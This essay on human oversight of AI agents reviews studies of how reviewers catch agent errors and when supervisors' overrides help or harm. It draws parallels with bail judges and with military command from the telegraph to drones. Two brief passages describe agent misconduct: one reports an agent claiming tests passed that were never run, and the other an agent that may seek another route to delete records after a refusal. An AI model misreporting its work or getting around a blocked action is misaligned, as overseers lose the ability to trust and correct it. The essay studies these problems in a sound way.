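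The effect of seeing an agent fail may not last long, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If the effect is that brief, an organisation that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

These were short exercises with artificial errors, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort. People might check their own company's billing code more carefully. But they would also have much more code to check and would find it harder to guess which test to run.

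### A map of the finished work

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, got a more encouraging result by reorganising the record. Their software turns the log of an agent's actions into a graph, with boxes for steps and lines showing how data passes between them. A reader can open any box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only the request, a progress list and the output. Their judgements of whether the task had succeeded were correct in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

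| Error in the finished task | Correct judgments without the graph | Correct judgments with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books did not get a sheet of their own | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Agent saved old customer reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

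The first two errors changed the shape of the graph. The articles followed the wrong lines, and the books lacked a third branch. In both cases the agent's steps matched a faulty request, so a reviewer had to compare them with what the user wanted.

The graph helped much less with the fictional place. It could show that the agent had assessed the candidate, but a reader still had to open the CV and realise that the place did not exist. The graph did contain a clue about the customer reviews. The agent had read the old reviews, but no line led from them to the step that saved the new ones. Four of the six participants missed this gap.

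This may help explain why a graph did well here when the flowchart did worst in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The flowchart's readers mostly needed to find errors inside individual steps, which an outline of the process tends to hide, but two of the four errors in the newer study were in the outline itself.

The experiment is seriously limited because every task that participants reviewed contained an error, so somebody who always answered "failed" would have been right every time. The graph might have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good work from bad. Other results suggest that it did more than raise suspicion. Participants with the graph recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and most of those who caught the two structural errors said that the graph had helped them. A study that included successful tasks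 would show whether the graph helps people tell good work from bad.

Wu, Wang and colleagues also recorded how participants did their reviews. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and the two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. Participants who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23. Careful people may be more likely to make such comparisons, so the comparisons may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits the experiment on silent defects, where looking at more material mattered less than finding something that could contradict the agent.

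### Doing the work again

A reviewer can always get independent evidence by doing the task herself, and people seem to drift towards this. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

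Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They found this inefficient and often frustrating, because they had to read everything and then make the comparison too. On reflection, they preferred to concentrate on answers where a mistake was likely or would matter most, such as those given no marks or full marks and those from students who had narrowly failed. When they designed their own screens for the job, two of the four groups left out a button to accept or reject each grade. They wanted a single button to finish the task, partly to avoid being drawn back into grading.

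Faas and colleagues did not measure how many wrong grades people caught, so the workshops cannot show that regrading is poor oversight. It may well be the most reliable kind, because the reviewer forms her own judgment before she sees whether the system agrees. Being told to check whether the grades were correct also encouraged people to regrade. But regrading takes time, and a reviewer who runs out of time leaves some answers unchecked only because they came later in the pile.

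### Evidence that could show the agent to be wrong

The useful evidence in these studies would have looked different if the agent had done the job properly. For example, the actual shopping cart held two items instead of three, and a charge with an equal refund did not come to zero. A sensible plan, a tick based on the agent's own claim and a test that passes either way can all appear in the record whether or not the job was done properly, however much detail accompanies them.

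For the shop's developer, a good record might begin with the sentence "treats equal charges within ten minutes as one purchase". Beside it would be the result of buying the same gift card twice, with a link to the test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose a similar record, in which software links each claimed outcome to the action that verified it and marks claims that have no such action. That would have exposed the report that tests had passed when nobody had run them. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also asked to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which is often hard to spot in an ordinary list of actions.

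Listing assumptions is probably not enough. The interface in their third study listed them, and participants still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. The reviewer, ordinary software or a second model that writes a critique for her also has to check the assumptions against a source other than the agent's account. None of these studies tested listing and checking together, so the benefit of doing both remains a reasonable guess.

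Approval prompts are poorly suited to showing such evidence because they appear before there is any result. For example, the edit that made the second gift card free looked like a good fix, and the error became apparent only when someone tried to buy two.

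## When a supervisor's corrections help and when they do harm

To correct an agent, the developer has to know what it should do instead, as well as spot the fault. She may also see a fault where there is none. Suppose the agent's repair is sound but looks odd to her, and she tells it to use a more familiar method that brings the double charges back. Anyone who can overrule an agent will sometimes make this mistake, as distant commanders have when overruling officers in the field. Whether supervision helps therefore depends on how many mistakes the supervisor corrects and how many she introduces.

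### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a supervisor corrects 30% of an agent's wrong steps and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the agent gets 60 steps in 100 right, she corrects 12 of the 40 wrong steps and spoils 3 right ones, so accuracy rises to 69%. If the agent gets 90 right, she corrects 3 of the 10 wrong steps and spoils an average of 4.5 right ones, so accuracy falls to 88.5%. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the better agent makes fewer mistakes for her to correct and takes more right steps that she might spoil.

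In general, let *a* be the share of steps the agent gets right by itself, *r* the share of wrong steps she repairs and *s* the share of right steps she spoils. Her overrides change the agent's accuracy by

(1 − a) × r − a × s.

This is zero when a = r ÷ (r + s), which here is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. If the agent is more accurate than that, she does more harm than good, even without counting her time.

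A small loss of accuracy on each step can add up. If a task takes ten steps and any wrong step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of its tasks, while one at 88.5% completes 29%. Agents can often notice and repair their own mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller.

The calculation assumes that all errors do equal harm. If each wrong step the supervisor repairs would have done ten times as much harm as a step she spoils, her corrections would do more good than harm until the agent was right about 98% of the time. Checking deletions from a live database can therefore still help when the agent is too accurate for checks on ordinary edits to be useful, which is a reason to choose carefully which actions to review.

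It also assumes that the supervisor's skill stays fixed as the agent improves, which is doubtful. A better agent probably stops making obvious mistakes first, leaving subtler ones. If she can repair only 15% of those, her break-even point falls from 86% to 75%. But she may also learn to leave a good agent alone. If she spoils only 1% of right steps and still repairs 30% of wrong ones, her break-even point rises to about 97%.

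### An accurate warning can still do harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derived the same condition for whole tasks and tested it on agents. A small AI model, called a critic, took the place of the human supervisor. The critic was good at predicting failure. About 94% of the time, it rated a step from a run that would fail as riskier than one from a run that would succeed. When the critic rated failure as likely, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and warned the agent.

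The intervention's effect depended heavily on how often the agent succeeded alone. On questions that require facts from several documents, the three agents succeeded 57% to 70% of the time without help. The best of four versions of the intervention did not change GLM-4.7's success rate, but it lowered Qwen-3-8B's by about 2 percentage points and MiniMax-M2.1's by more than 25. On simulated household chores, where the agents alone succeeded in 6% to 16% of tasks, the best version raised their success rates by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

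In a pilot run of the household chores with Qwen-3-8B, interventions rescued about 12% of the tasks that would have failed and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded. They still did more good than harm because the agent failed 89% of the time, more than the break-even rate of 82%.

In these results, the same critic barely affected one agent and made another much worse, so *r* and *s* depend on the agent as well as the supervisor. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would have added only 4 to 8 points, because some agents cope badly with being interrupted. However, the critic only warned that something was wrong. A person who could explain the mistake might rescue more tasks and ruin fewer.

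### People with the last word over an AI system

Most of the evidence on human supervisors comes from single decisions, where an AI system makes a suggestion and a person accepts or changes it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

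The second figure compares each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a person to an AI system. When Vaccaro and colleagues separated the two cases, combinations beat people by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The loss of 0.54 is more relevant to someone supervising a highly capable agent. Comparing combinations with the better of the two is also a demanding test, since an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better.

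One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different materials, and the AI happened to be right 73% of the time in two of the tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 answers wrong in both tasks. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors, but in the review task they introduced more errors than they corrected. The AI's accuracy therefore cannot explain why supervision helped in one task and hurt in the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

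Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with newer AI. Across 420 papers on generative AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but not the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did most of the work of finding papers and extracting data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. Results tended to be better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain this.

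A person and an AI can also combine their judgments without either overruling the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone. The people and the AI systems made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Even a skilled supervisor cannot offer this benefit if she makes the same mistakes as the agent.

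### Judges and hiring managers

Bail judges assess defendants for a living, whereas volunteers in an experiment may care little about the result or know little about the task. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, so researchers can check whether their overrides helped.

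The researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They could not simply compare misconduct rates, because a judge may override the algorithm to release more people, even if she agrees about who is risky. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Since defendants came before judges more or less at random, the researchers could extrapolate from judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk to a judge who released everyone.

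They found that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told the two groups apart by counting overrides. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

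The conclusions depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that judges were trying to do what the law required. If some judges had other goals, their overrides might not have been mistakes by their own standards. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with other estimation methods and definitions of misconduct, which makes it less likely that these assumptions explain the whole difference.

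*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar problem at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced a job test at different times in 131 locations, and the people they hired with it stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. Data on hourly output from some of the firms made it unlikely that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work. The study compared managers' overall records, so some individual exceptions may still have been wise.

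The judges and managers were overruling tools built to predict one outcome from many past cases. A developer's repair may have no close precedent, and she may know far more about her shop than a judge can learn about a case from a short report. The studies therefore support the claim that experienced professionals can be bad at choosing when to overrule more strongly than the claim that developers usually are.

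### Taking part in an agent's planning and execution

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested both kinds of involvement on an agent that used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time. They divided 248 people into four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could check and change each action as the agent carried out the plan, a third could do both, and the fourth left everything to the agent. Each person worked through six simulated everyday tasks.

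| Task | Agent alone | User edits plan | User checks actions | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The figures show how often the final result was correct. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so people could fix the problem only by editing the plan. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it often made it worse. The trip plan was also correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, and some people caught this when they checked its actions.

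The averages for the four conditions did not differ reliably, but the results for individual tasks fit the arithmetic. Human involvement made results worse on tasks the agent nearly always got right, and improved them on tasks it nearly always got wrong if people could reach the part that was wrong. Involvement also made the work more demanding, and participants felt less confident in the results.

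He and colleagues conclude that checking actions brought more consistent benefits than editing plans. This seems to count against having people supervise plans instead of steps. However, editing a plan in this experiment meant rewriting a detailed list of steps and sub-steps in a strict format, which is closer to directing the agent step by step than to setting a goal and limits. Users also could not return to the plan once the agent had started.

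*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for supervising individual steps. Its browser extension shows the person each proposed action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless she objects. She can also pause the agent, do some steps herself and hand the task back. On 27 web tasks, an agent using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% with a person supervising, while people working without the agent succeeded 89% of the time. On average, the supervisor performed only about one of the seven or eight steps in a task, usually stepping in because the agent was stuck or had made an obvious mistake.

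The supervisors were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well and were motivated to pay attention. The tasks were also short, so nobody had to watch hundreds of actions. Even so, the experiment shows that close supervision can work when the agent's mistakes are obvious and the supervisor has to act only when she sees one. With a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, success rose from 4% to 81%, but the supervisor had to do almost half the steps and would have done better alone.

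A stronger agent should gain less from such help, because it would fail fewer of these tasks alone than GPT-4o, which failed more than half. Vasudev and colleagues tested two newer models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, and interventions mostly left them no better or made them worse. But both models are well behind the leading agents of late 2026, and the critic that interrupted them had no extra information about the task, whereas a human supervisor often does.

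### What the supervisor knows and the agent does not

*Magentic-UI* (2025), which introduced the web agent used in the Seattle Aquarium task, mentions that the agent assumed one user did not live in Washington State. The user knew where they lived, but the agent could not have learned this by browsing more skillfully. Similarly, the shop's developer may know that customers often buy several gift cards in a row, which would be enough reason to reject a rule that treats equal charges as duplicates.

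As an agent gets better at everything else, a growing share of its remaining mistakes may concern things that only the supervisor knows. Suppose the supervisor in the first example works with the agent that gets 90% of steps right, and most of its errors are of this kind. If she repairs 70% of them and still spoils 5% of the right steps, accuracy rises to 92.5% instead of falling to 88.5%, and her break-even point rises to about 93%. If she also leaves technical choices to the agent and spoils only 1% of the right steps, the break-even point is nearly 99%.

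Experiments with real users suggest that such knowledge is valuable. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions. Users preferred the joint result to what an agent produced alone in 86% of travel-planning sessions, 74% of data-analysis sessions and 66% of sessions writing a survey of related research. A traveller who cannot list everything she wants from a trip can still say what is wrong with a draft. However, participants may have favoured work they had helped to produce, and the agent working alone saw only the original request, so a fuller request might have reduced the difference.

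Tests with simulated users can separate the effects of a supervisor's knowledge and intelligence more cleanly. *Magentic-UI* used GPT-4o for both the agent and a simulated user, but gave the user a human-written plan for solving each task. Success on 162 general research questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. When a more capable model, o4-mini, simulated the user without the plan, success rose only to 42.6%. This suggests that a supervisor's knowledge can matter more than her intelligence, although a plan for solving the task is unusually helpful knowledge. The simulated user also supplied an answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which accounts for some of the gain.

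*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 397 tasks in which a simulated user had something to contribute, such as a fact, an unstated limit or a new goal. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were already dated by then. In one example, a customer wants to move to the cheapest economy flight, but an agent that asks no questions keeps the original business-class cabin. Letting the user take part raised the average success rate by 8.4 points. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing, apparently because it could not use the help.

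More help did not always improve results. In a further test with GPT-4.1, the simulated user volunteered relevant information at a fixed point instead of only joining in as an equal partner. With this change, 27 tasks that had failed now succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded now failed. Among the research tasks, 8 of the 10 failures became successes and 7 of the 20 successes became failures, a net gain of one task. At those rates, an agent that already solved about 70% of the tasks would have gained nothing. The numbers are small, and some tasks might have come out differently on a second run even without the extra information.

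A supervisor who has useful knowledge doesn't necessarily need to approve every action. She can put much of what she knows in the original request, and the agent can ask for some of the rest. The simulated user with the human-written plan gave feedback on the agent's plan before work began, and the agent then asked for help in only 10% of tasks. As agents get better at asking questions, or at finding the answers in a user's files, they may need fewer corrections of this kind.

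Changes of mind are harder to plan for. Most of the 12 people who tested the agent for *Magentic-UI* changed part of the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. One complained that the agent had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four asked for approval prompts to offer a third choice besides yes and no, so that they could tell the agent something neither answer conveyed.

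## Military command at a distance, from the telegraph to the drone feed

A user who wants an option besides yes and no wants to give the agent information and let it work out what to do. Armed forces have had a similar choice since the telegraph first connected governments with armies in the field. When headquarters has useful information, it can send the officer on the spot either the facts or an order.

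Before the telegraph, a general several days' ride from his capital had to decide most things himself. According to *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009), generals in England began sending daily plans to the front by telegraph during the Crimean War of 1853–56. Radio and then drone video let senior officers direct single ships and eventually single soldiers. The telegraph changed colonial government too, but in war the effects of an order often appear within hours.

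### How a better channel can lead to worse decisions

A headquarters sees only part of what is happening, however good the channel. A report contains only what somebody noticed, had time to send and was willing to admit, and a camera shows only what it points at. The information also arrives late. Suppose a report takes an hour to write, send and decode, the staff discuss it for half an hour, and their order takes another half-hour to arrive. By then, the order is based on a situation two hours old. This delay hardly matters in a siege, but in a retreat it can make the order useless or dangerous.

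Subordinates who are closely directed learn to ask before acting, because an officer who acts alone and fails can expect blame, while one who waited for orders can blame the delay. Headquarters then has more to decide. If 20 units each refer one question an hour to a commander who needs ten minutes to answer it properly, they bring him 200 minutes of work every hour. He either falls further behind or answers without much thought. Singer quotes an Air Force officer in the Middle East who had information that could have saved lives, but it sat in somebody's e-mail queue for six hours.

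An AI agent that asks for approval stops until it gets an answer, whereas an army waiting for orders faces an enemy that keeps moving. Late orders are therefore a smaller problem for a developer than for a general, unless the agent is handling something that changes by the minute, such as an attack on a computer network. But the developer's view of the work is just as partial as the general's, and a developer who runs several agents at once can build up the same queue of requests.

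### Mission command and Moltke's warning

The main military answer to these problems is mission command, in which the superior sets an objective, explains its purpose, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Knowing the purpose helps the subordinate adapt when the plan no longer fits. Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge so that the enemy cannot bring up reserves, and he finds the reserves already crossing at a ford downstream. Because he knows the purpose, he can block the ford. If his orders mentioned only the bridge, he might capture it without stopping the reserves.

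The practice grew out of Prussia's defeat by Napoleon in 1806, after which the reformer Gerhard von Scharnhorst studied how the French had won. Goertemaker (2016) explains in *Helmuth von Moltke und das militärische Führungsdenken im 19. Jahrhundert* that Scharnhorst wanted junior as well as senior commanders to be trained to act boldly and independently within set limits. Later in the century, Prussian staff officers prepared for years to choose their own methods well. They planned imaginary campaigns, analysed past battles and spent several years at headquarters before serving with a regiment. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff* describes this training as a way to deal with one commander's inability to direct a mass army.

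Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian General Staff from 1857 to 1888, gave the best-known warning against supervision by wire. In the translation quoted by *An audacious decision can be arrived at by one man only* (2016), he pities the commander who must account for his plans every hour of every day, to a government delegate at his headquarters or through "a telegraph wire attached to his back". He argues that such a commander loses the independence, speed of decision and boldness that war requires. The passage probably comes from Moltke's history of the 1859 war in Italy, which the General Staff's historians republished in *Moltkes militärische Werke* (1904).

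Moltke was writing about governments that supervise their top general, so he was partly defending the independence of people like himself. Two of his other arguments apply at any rank. A commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's jobs and ends up with more than he can do. And if he gives many orders, his subordinates may carry out the essential one only incidentally, because minor ones obscure it. The developer in the payment example has a similar problem when the request to delete records is among 90 approval prompts.

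### A late order and a reprimand

In August 1915, as the Russian army retreated from the Germans, Aleksandr Svechin left a post at General Headquarters to command the 6th Finnish Rifle Regiment. He found that the troops were nothing like the army headquarters imagined. Roger McDermott, who edited and translated Svechin's account of his command, retells two episodes from it in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy.

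Near Buividy, a higher headquarters told Svechin to stay forward and protect the flank of a neighbouring corps. By the time the order reached him, the situation had changed and his regiment had been withdrawing for hours. His division then sent him what amounted to a reprimand for disobeying. When Svechin confronted the division's commander, he learned that the commander approved of the withdrawal. The staff had written the reprimand largely to protect themselves in their dealings with another formation.

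The delay explains why the order was wrong, but it doesn't explain the reprimand. The division's commander knew enough to see that the withdrawal was right, and he let the reprimand go out anyway. Anyone who later relied on the paperwork would have blamed the officer who withdrew. Written instructions at every step can therefore leave a detailed record that is wrong about who was at fault.

On the night of 29–30 August, with communications disrupted and the division in confusion, Svechin received an order to withdraw to another line. He left the details largely to his battalion commanders and watched. The regiment broke contact with the enemy, moved its equipment and reached the new position in good order. The order set the destination and the battalions worked out how to get there, which is how mission command is meant to work. However, Svechin is the source for both this story and the previous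 one, and both reflect well on him.

### The order to scatter convoy PQ 17

The destruction of convoy PQ 17 is much better documented. *Home Waters and the Arctic*, a chapter of the British official naval history, reconstructs it from British and German records. In late June 1942, 36 merchant ships left Iceland for the Soviet port of Archangel with tanks, aircraft and vehicles. Commander Jack Broome led the close escort, which included six destroyers. Rear-Admiral Louis Hamilton had four cruisers near the convoy, and Admiral John Tovey, who commanded the Home Fleet, was farther west with the battleships. Everyone feared the German battleship *Tirpitz* most.

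On the evening of 4 July, Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, had to judge from London whether the *Tirpitz* was about to attack.

| Time | At the Admiralty in London | With the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July, 7.30 p.m. | Staff expect fresh intelligence and tell Hamilton to stay with the convoy | Hamilton, who had planned to leave at 10 p.m., waits for the news |
| 8.30 p.m. | Pound's staff know that the *Tirpitz* has reached Altenfiord in northern Norway, but not whether she has left | Torpedo aircraft hit three ships, while the rest keep formation |
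| 9.11 to 9.36 p.m. | Pound orders the cruisers to withdraw at high speed, the convoy to disperse and then, in a third signal, to scatter | Hamilton and Broome conclude that the German ships are about to appear |
| 10.15 p.m. | Pound's staff have given no grounds beyond a "threat of surface ships" | Broome passes on the order and takes his destroyers to join the cruisers |
| 5 July, 2.38 a.m. | Staff tell Tovey that they do not know whether the German ships have sailed | The merchant ships are scattering across the Barents Sea |

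Hamilton and Broome took the three signals to be the further information they had been promised, but none of their conclusions was correct. Pound's staff mentioned high speed only because submarines were gathering on the cruisers' route home. "Scatter" replaced "disperse" as a technical correction, because dispersing ships stay near each other for some hours, while scattering ships set off at once in different directions. The last signal carried a more urgent priority than the one before it, apparently because of a drafting mistake.

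The *Tirpitz* left harbour at about 11 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the order to scatter. She turned back that evening because aircraft and submarines were already sinking the merchant ships without her. The Germans sank a rescue ship and 23 of the 34 merchant ships that had not turned back early in the voyage. Other accounts put the loss at 24 of 35 merchant ships. The lost cargo included 430 tanks and 210 aircraft.

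Nobody had clearly decided to leave the merchant ships without destroyers. Pound had ordered only the cruisers to withdraw. Broome took his destroyers to join them because he expected a battle, and he assumed someone would send him back once the danger had passed. Hamilton kept the destroyers because he thought the main fleet might need them. Tovey, who commanded both men, learned where the destroyers were only at 6.30 p.m. on 5 July, about 21 hours after they had left. The Admiralty had bypassed him and given orders directly, and each officer acted on a different idea of what the others knew.

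### Was the fault in what the Admiralty knew or in what it sent?

The Admiralty had intelligence that PQ 17's escort lacked, so this was not a simple case of a distant headquarters overruling people who knew better. The Admiralty's codebreakers were reading German naval messages, and nobody on Broome's bridge could have found out for himself that the *Tirpitz* had reached Altenfiord.

This intelligence supported keeping the convoy together. Norman Denning, an intelligence officer at the Admiralty, thought the *Tirpitz* was still at anchor. The Germans had not warned their submarines to keep clear of the convoy, British submarines off the coast had seen nothing, and there was none of the radio traffic that had accompanied her earlier sortie. Pound asked whether Denning could assure him that she was in harbour. Denning could not, because he expected firm evidence only after she had left. He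 had also wanted to tell the fleet that she was probably still at Altenfiord, but that line was dropped after a discussion with Pound.

Pound therefore had good information and drew a doubtful conclusion from it. A rough calculation shows how confident he needed to be. By the time he gave the order, 31 merchant ships remained. The previous eastbound convoy, PQ 16, had stayed together under heavy air attack and lost seven of its 35 ships. At that rate PQ 17 would have lost about six more. If the *Tirpitz* had caught the convoy in formation, it might have lost all 31. Scattering cost 20. If *p* is the chance of an attack by surface ships, keeping together was worse than scattering only if

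6 + 25 × p > 20,

which means that *p* had to be above 56%. Pound could not know the 20 in advance, and the *Tirpitz* could have sunk some of the scattered ships as well, which would raise the figure. Still, the order made sense only if an attack was more likely than not. *Home Waters and the Arctic* points out that German raiders had repeatedly avoided convoys with a proper escort.

The form of the order then removed any chance of correcting the mistake, because the Admiralty did not say whether the order rested on a sighting or on the lack of one. The official history argues that Pound's staff should have sent the proposal and the reasons for it, and left the decision to the officers at sea. It concludes that they would undoubtedly have kept the convoy together. Tovey made a similar complaint to the Admiralty, which replied that it would have been unfair to put such a responsibility on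 an officer of Broome's rank. That reply concerns who should take the blame as much as who could judge best.

Tovey's search for the *Tirpitz* four months earlier is a useful comparison, because it involved the same headquarters, admiral and battleship. On 8 March 1942 the *Tirpitz* was hunting convoy PQ 12. Tovey decided he had missed her and turned towards Iceland. At 5.30 p.m. the Admiralty signalled that she might still be looking for the convoy near Bear Island. She was, and Tovey turned back. Later that night the Admiralty told him, again correctly, that she was heading south. Aircraft from his carrier found her the next morning, but all their torpedoes missed.

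During the same operation the Admiralty ordered the convoy to pass north of Bear Island. The officers sailing with it disregarded the order because they had already met heavy pack ice south of the island. The Admiralty had intelligence on the *Tirpitz* and was right about the ship, but it misjudged the ice, which the officers could see. Its signals helped in that operation when they passed on information that only the Admiralty had.

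Sending facts instead of orders is not always possible. If the *Tirpitz* had been an hour away, the convoy would have needed to scatter at once, and one of Pound's deputies pointed out that it was running out of sea room to do so. But when there is time, sending facts would also suit a developer supervising an agent. Telling the agent "this database is live" lets it reconsider everything it planned to do there, whereas refusing one deletion may only lead it to look for another way to delete the records.

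### Helicopters over Vietnam and generals watching video

In Vietnam, American commanders could watch the ground from helicopters while talking to their subordinates by radio. The historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), describes a company commander in a firefight with his battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander above that and sometimes the division commander higher still. Each could radio him to ask what was happening. The officer who most needed to concentrate on the fight therefore had to spend part of it explaining the situation to superiors who could see little more than treetops.

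Van Creveld argued more broadly that an organisation can deal with uncertainty by gathering more information or by arranging itself to need less. It needs less when its small units have the people and equipment to handle most problems alone. He thought that armies had usually done better this way, and that American headquarters in Vietnam had created much of their own need for information by trying to centralise so many decisions.

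He did not think commanders should stop looking. He used the phrase "directed telescope" for the trusted observers whom commanders send to see something for themselves. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) traces the idea back to Alexander the Great. Napoleon found that his army's routine reports lacked detail and were sometimes biased, especially about morale and leadership. So he told an aide to visit one corps and describe its infantry, its hospitals and the rumours going round the camp. This let him check what his marshals told him without taking over the corps. A developer can do the same by testing an agent's repair herself instead of relying on its report. Napoleon's aides often spoke in his name, however, so it could still be unclear whether they were observing or directing.

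By the time Singer wrote, generals could watch individual houses from another continent. He describes a four-star general who proudly recalled watching two hours of Predator drone video before ordering a strike on a compound and choosing the size of the bomb himself. Singer calls such people "tactical generals". He also interviewed officers who had received such close direction. During one battle in Iraq, four generals told a battalion commander where to position his units. While a captain was hunting an escaped insurgent, a brigadier general four levels above him watched on video and contacted him, wanting to position individual soldiers.

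Live video removes most of the delay but leaves a partial picture, which may be more misleading because it looks complete. In Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because they had planned for Americans to be there. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks saw units on his electronic map with no Iraqi forces near them, concluded they were idle, and berated his ground commander. The units were actually in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups too small to have their own symbols on the map.

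Intervening also takes a commander's time away from other work. Singer asks who was doing the general's job while he was choosing a bomb. The captains and majors he had replaced could not decide questions of strategy for him. A former commander of a Predator squadron worried that lieutenants would learn to rely on someone at a distant screen to make decisions, and might one day sit at that screen without ever having made such decisions themselves.

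Singer also gives the case for the tactical general. Commanders understand their own intent best, subordinates have lost battles by misreading it, and a general who follows events can change a plan that no longer fits them. The general with the Predator video would also have to answer for civilian deaths if the strike went wrong. He may have been right to watch for two hours before an irreversible act, provided that he didn't do it for every strike and the target stayed where it was.

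### Command under drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, drones watch movement far behind the front, and a brigade commander can see live what only a platoon or company commander would once have seen. McDermott argues that this makes micromanagement easier, though the commander still doesn't see everything. A blue symbol on a screen shows where a company is, but it may not show that its leader hasn't slept for two days, that two platoons have lost their most experienced sergeants, or that the unit lacks the electronic protection it would need to move.

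Jamming gives armies another reason to delegate. A unit used to detailed direction may be helpless when its connection fails, even if the directions it received were good. US Army doctrine calls for subordinates to make decisions because no headquarters can control every important action in combat. McDermott thinks armies should test how units cope in exercises where communications collapse and reports from the front contradict the digital map.

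He draws these conclusions mainly from Svechin and from general features of the war. He does not compare units whose commanders intervened through drone video with units whose commanders held back, or describe a battle lost because of such intervention. The risk he raises is plausible in Ukraine, but his evidence does not show how often commanders there intervene this way or how much harm it does.

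### When leaders had good reasons for tight control

President Lincoln began to direct the American Civil War by telegraph partly because his generals were hiding things from him. According to *What Lincoln's Telegraph Can Teach Us about Wartime Adaptation* (Tilley, 2022), George McClellan, the commanding general, kept the news of the Union's 1861 defeat at Ball's Bluff to himself, and his telegraph operators told Lincoln they had no news. Lincoln found out that evening when he noticed a telegram on McClellan's desk. The government later moved the telegraph centre next door to the White House, and Lincoln spent more time there than anywhere except the White House.

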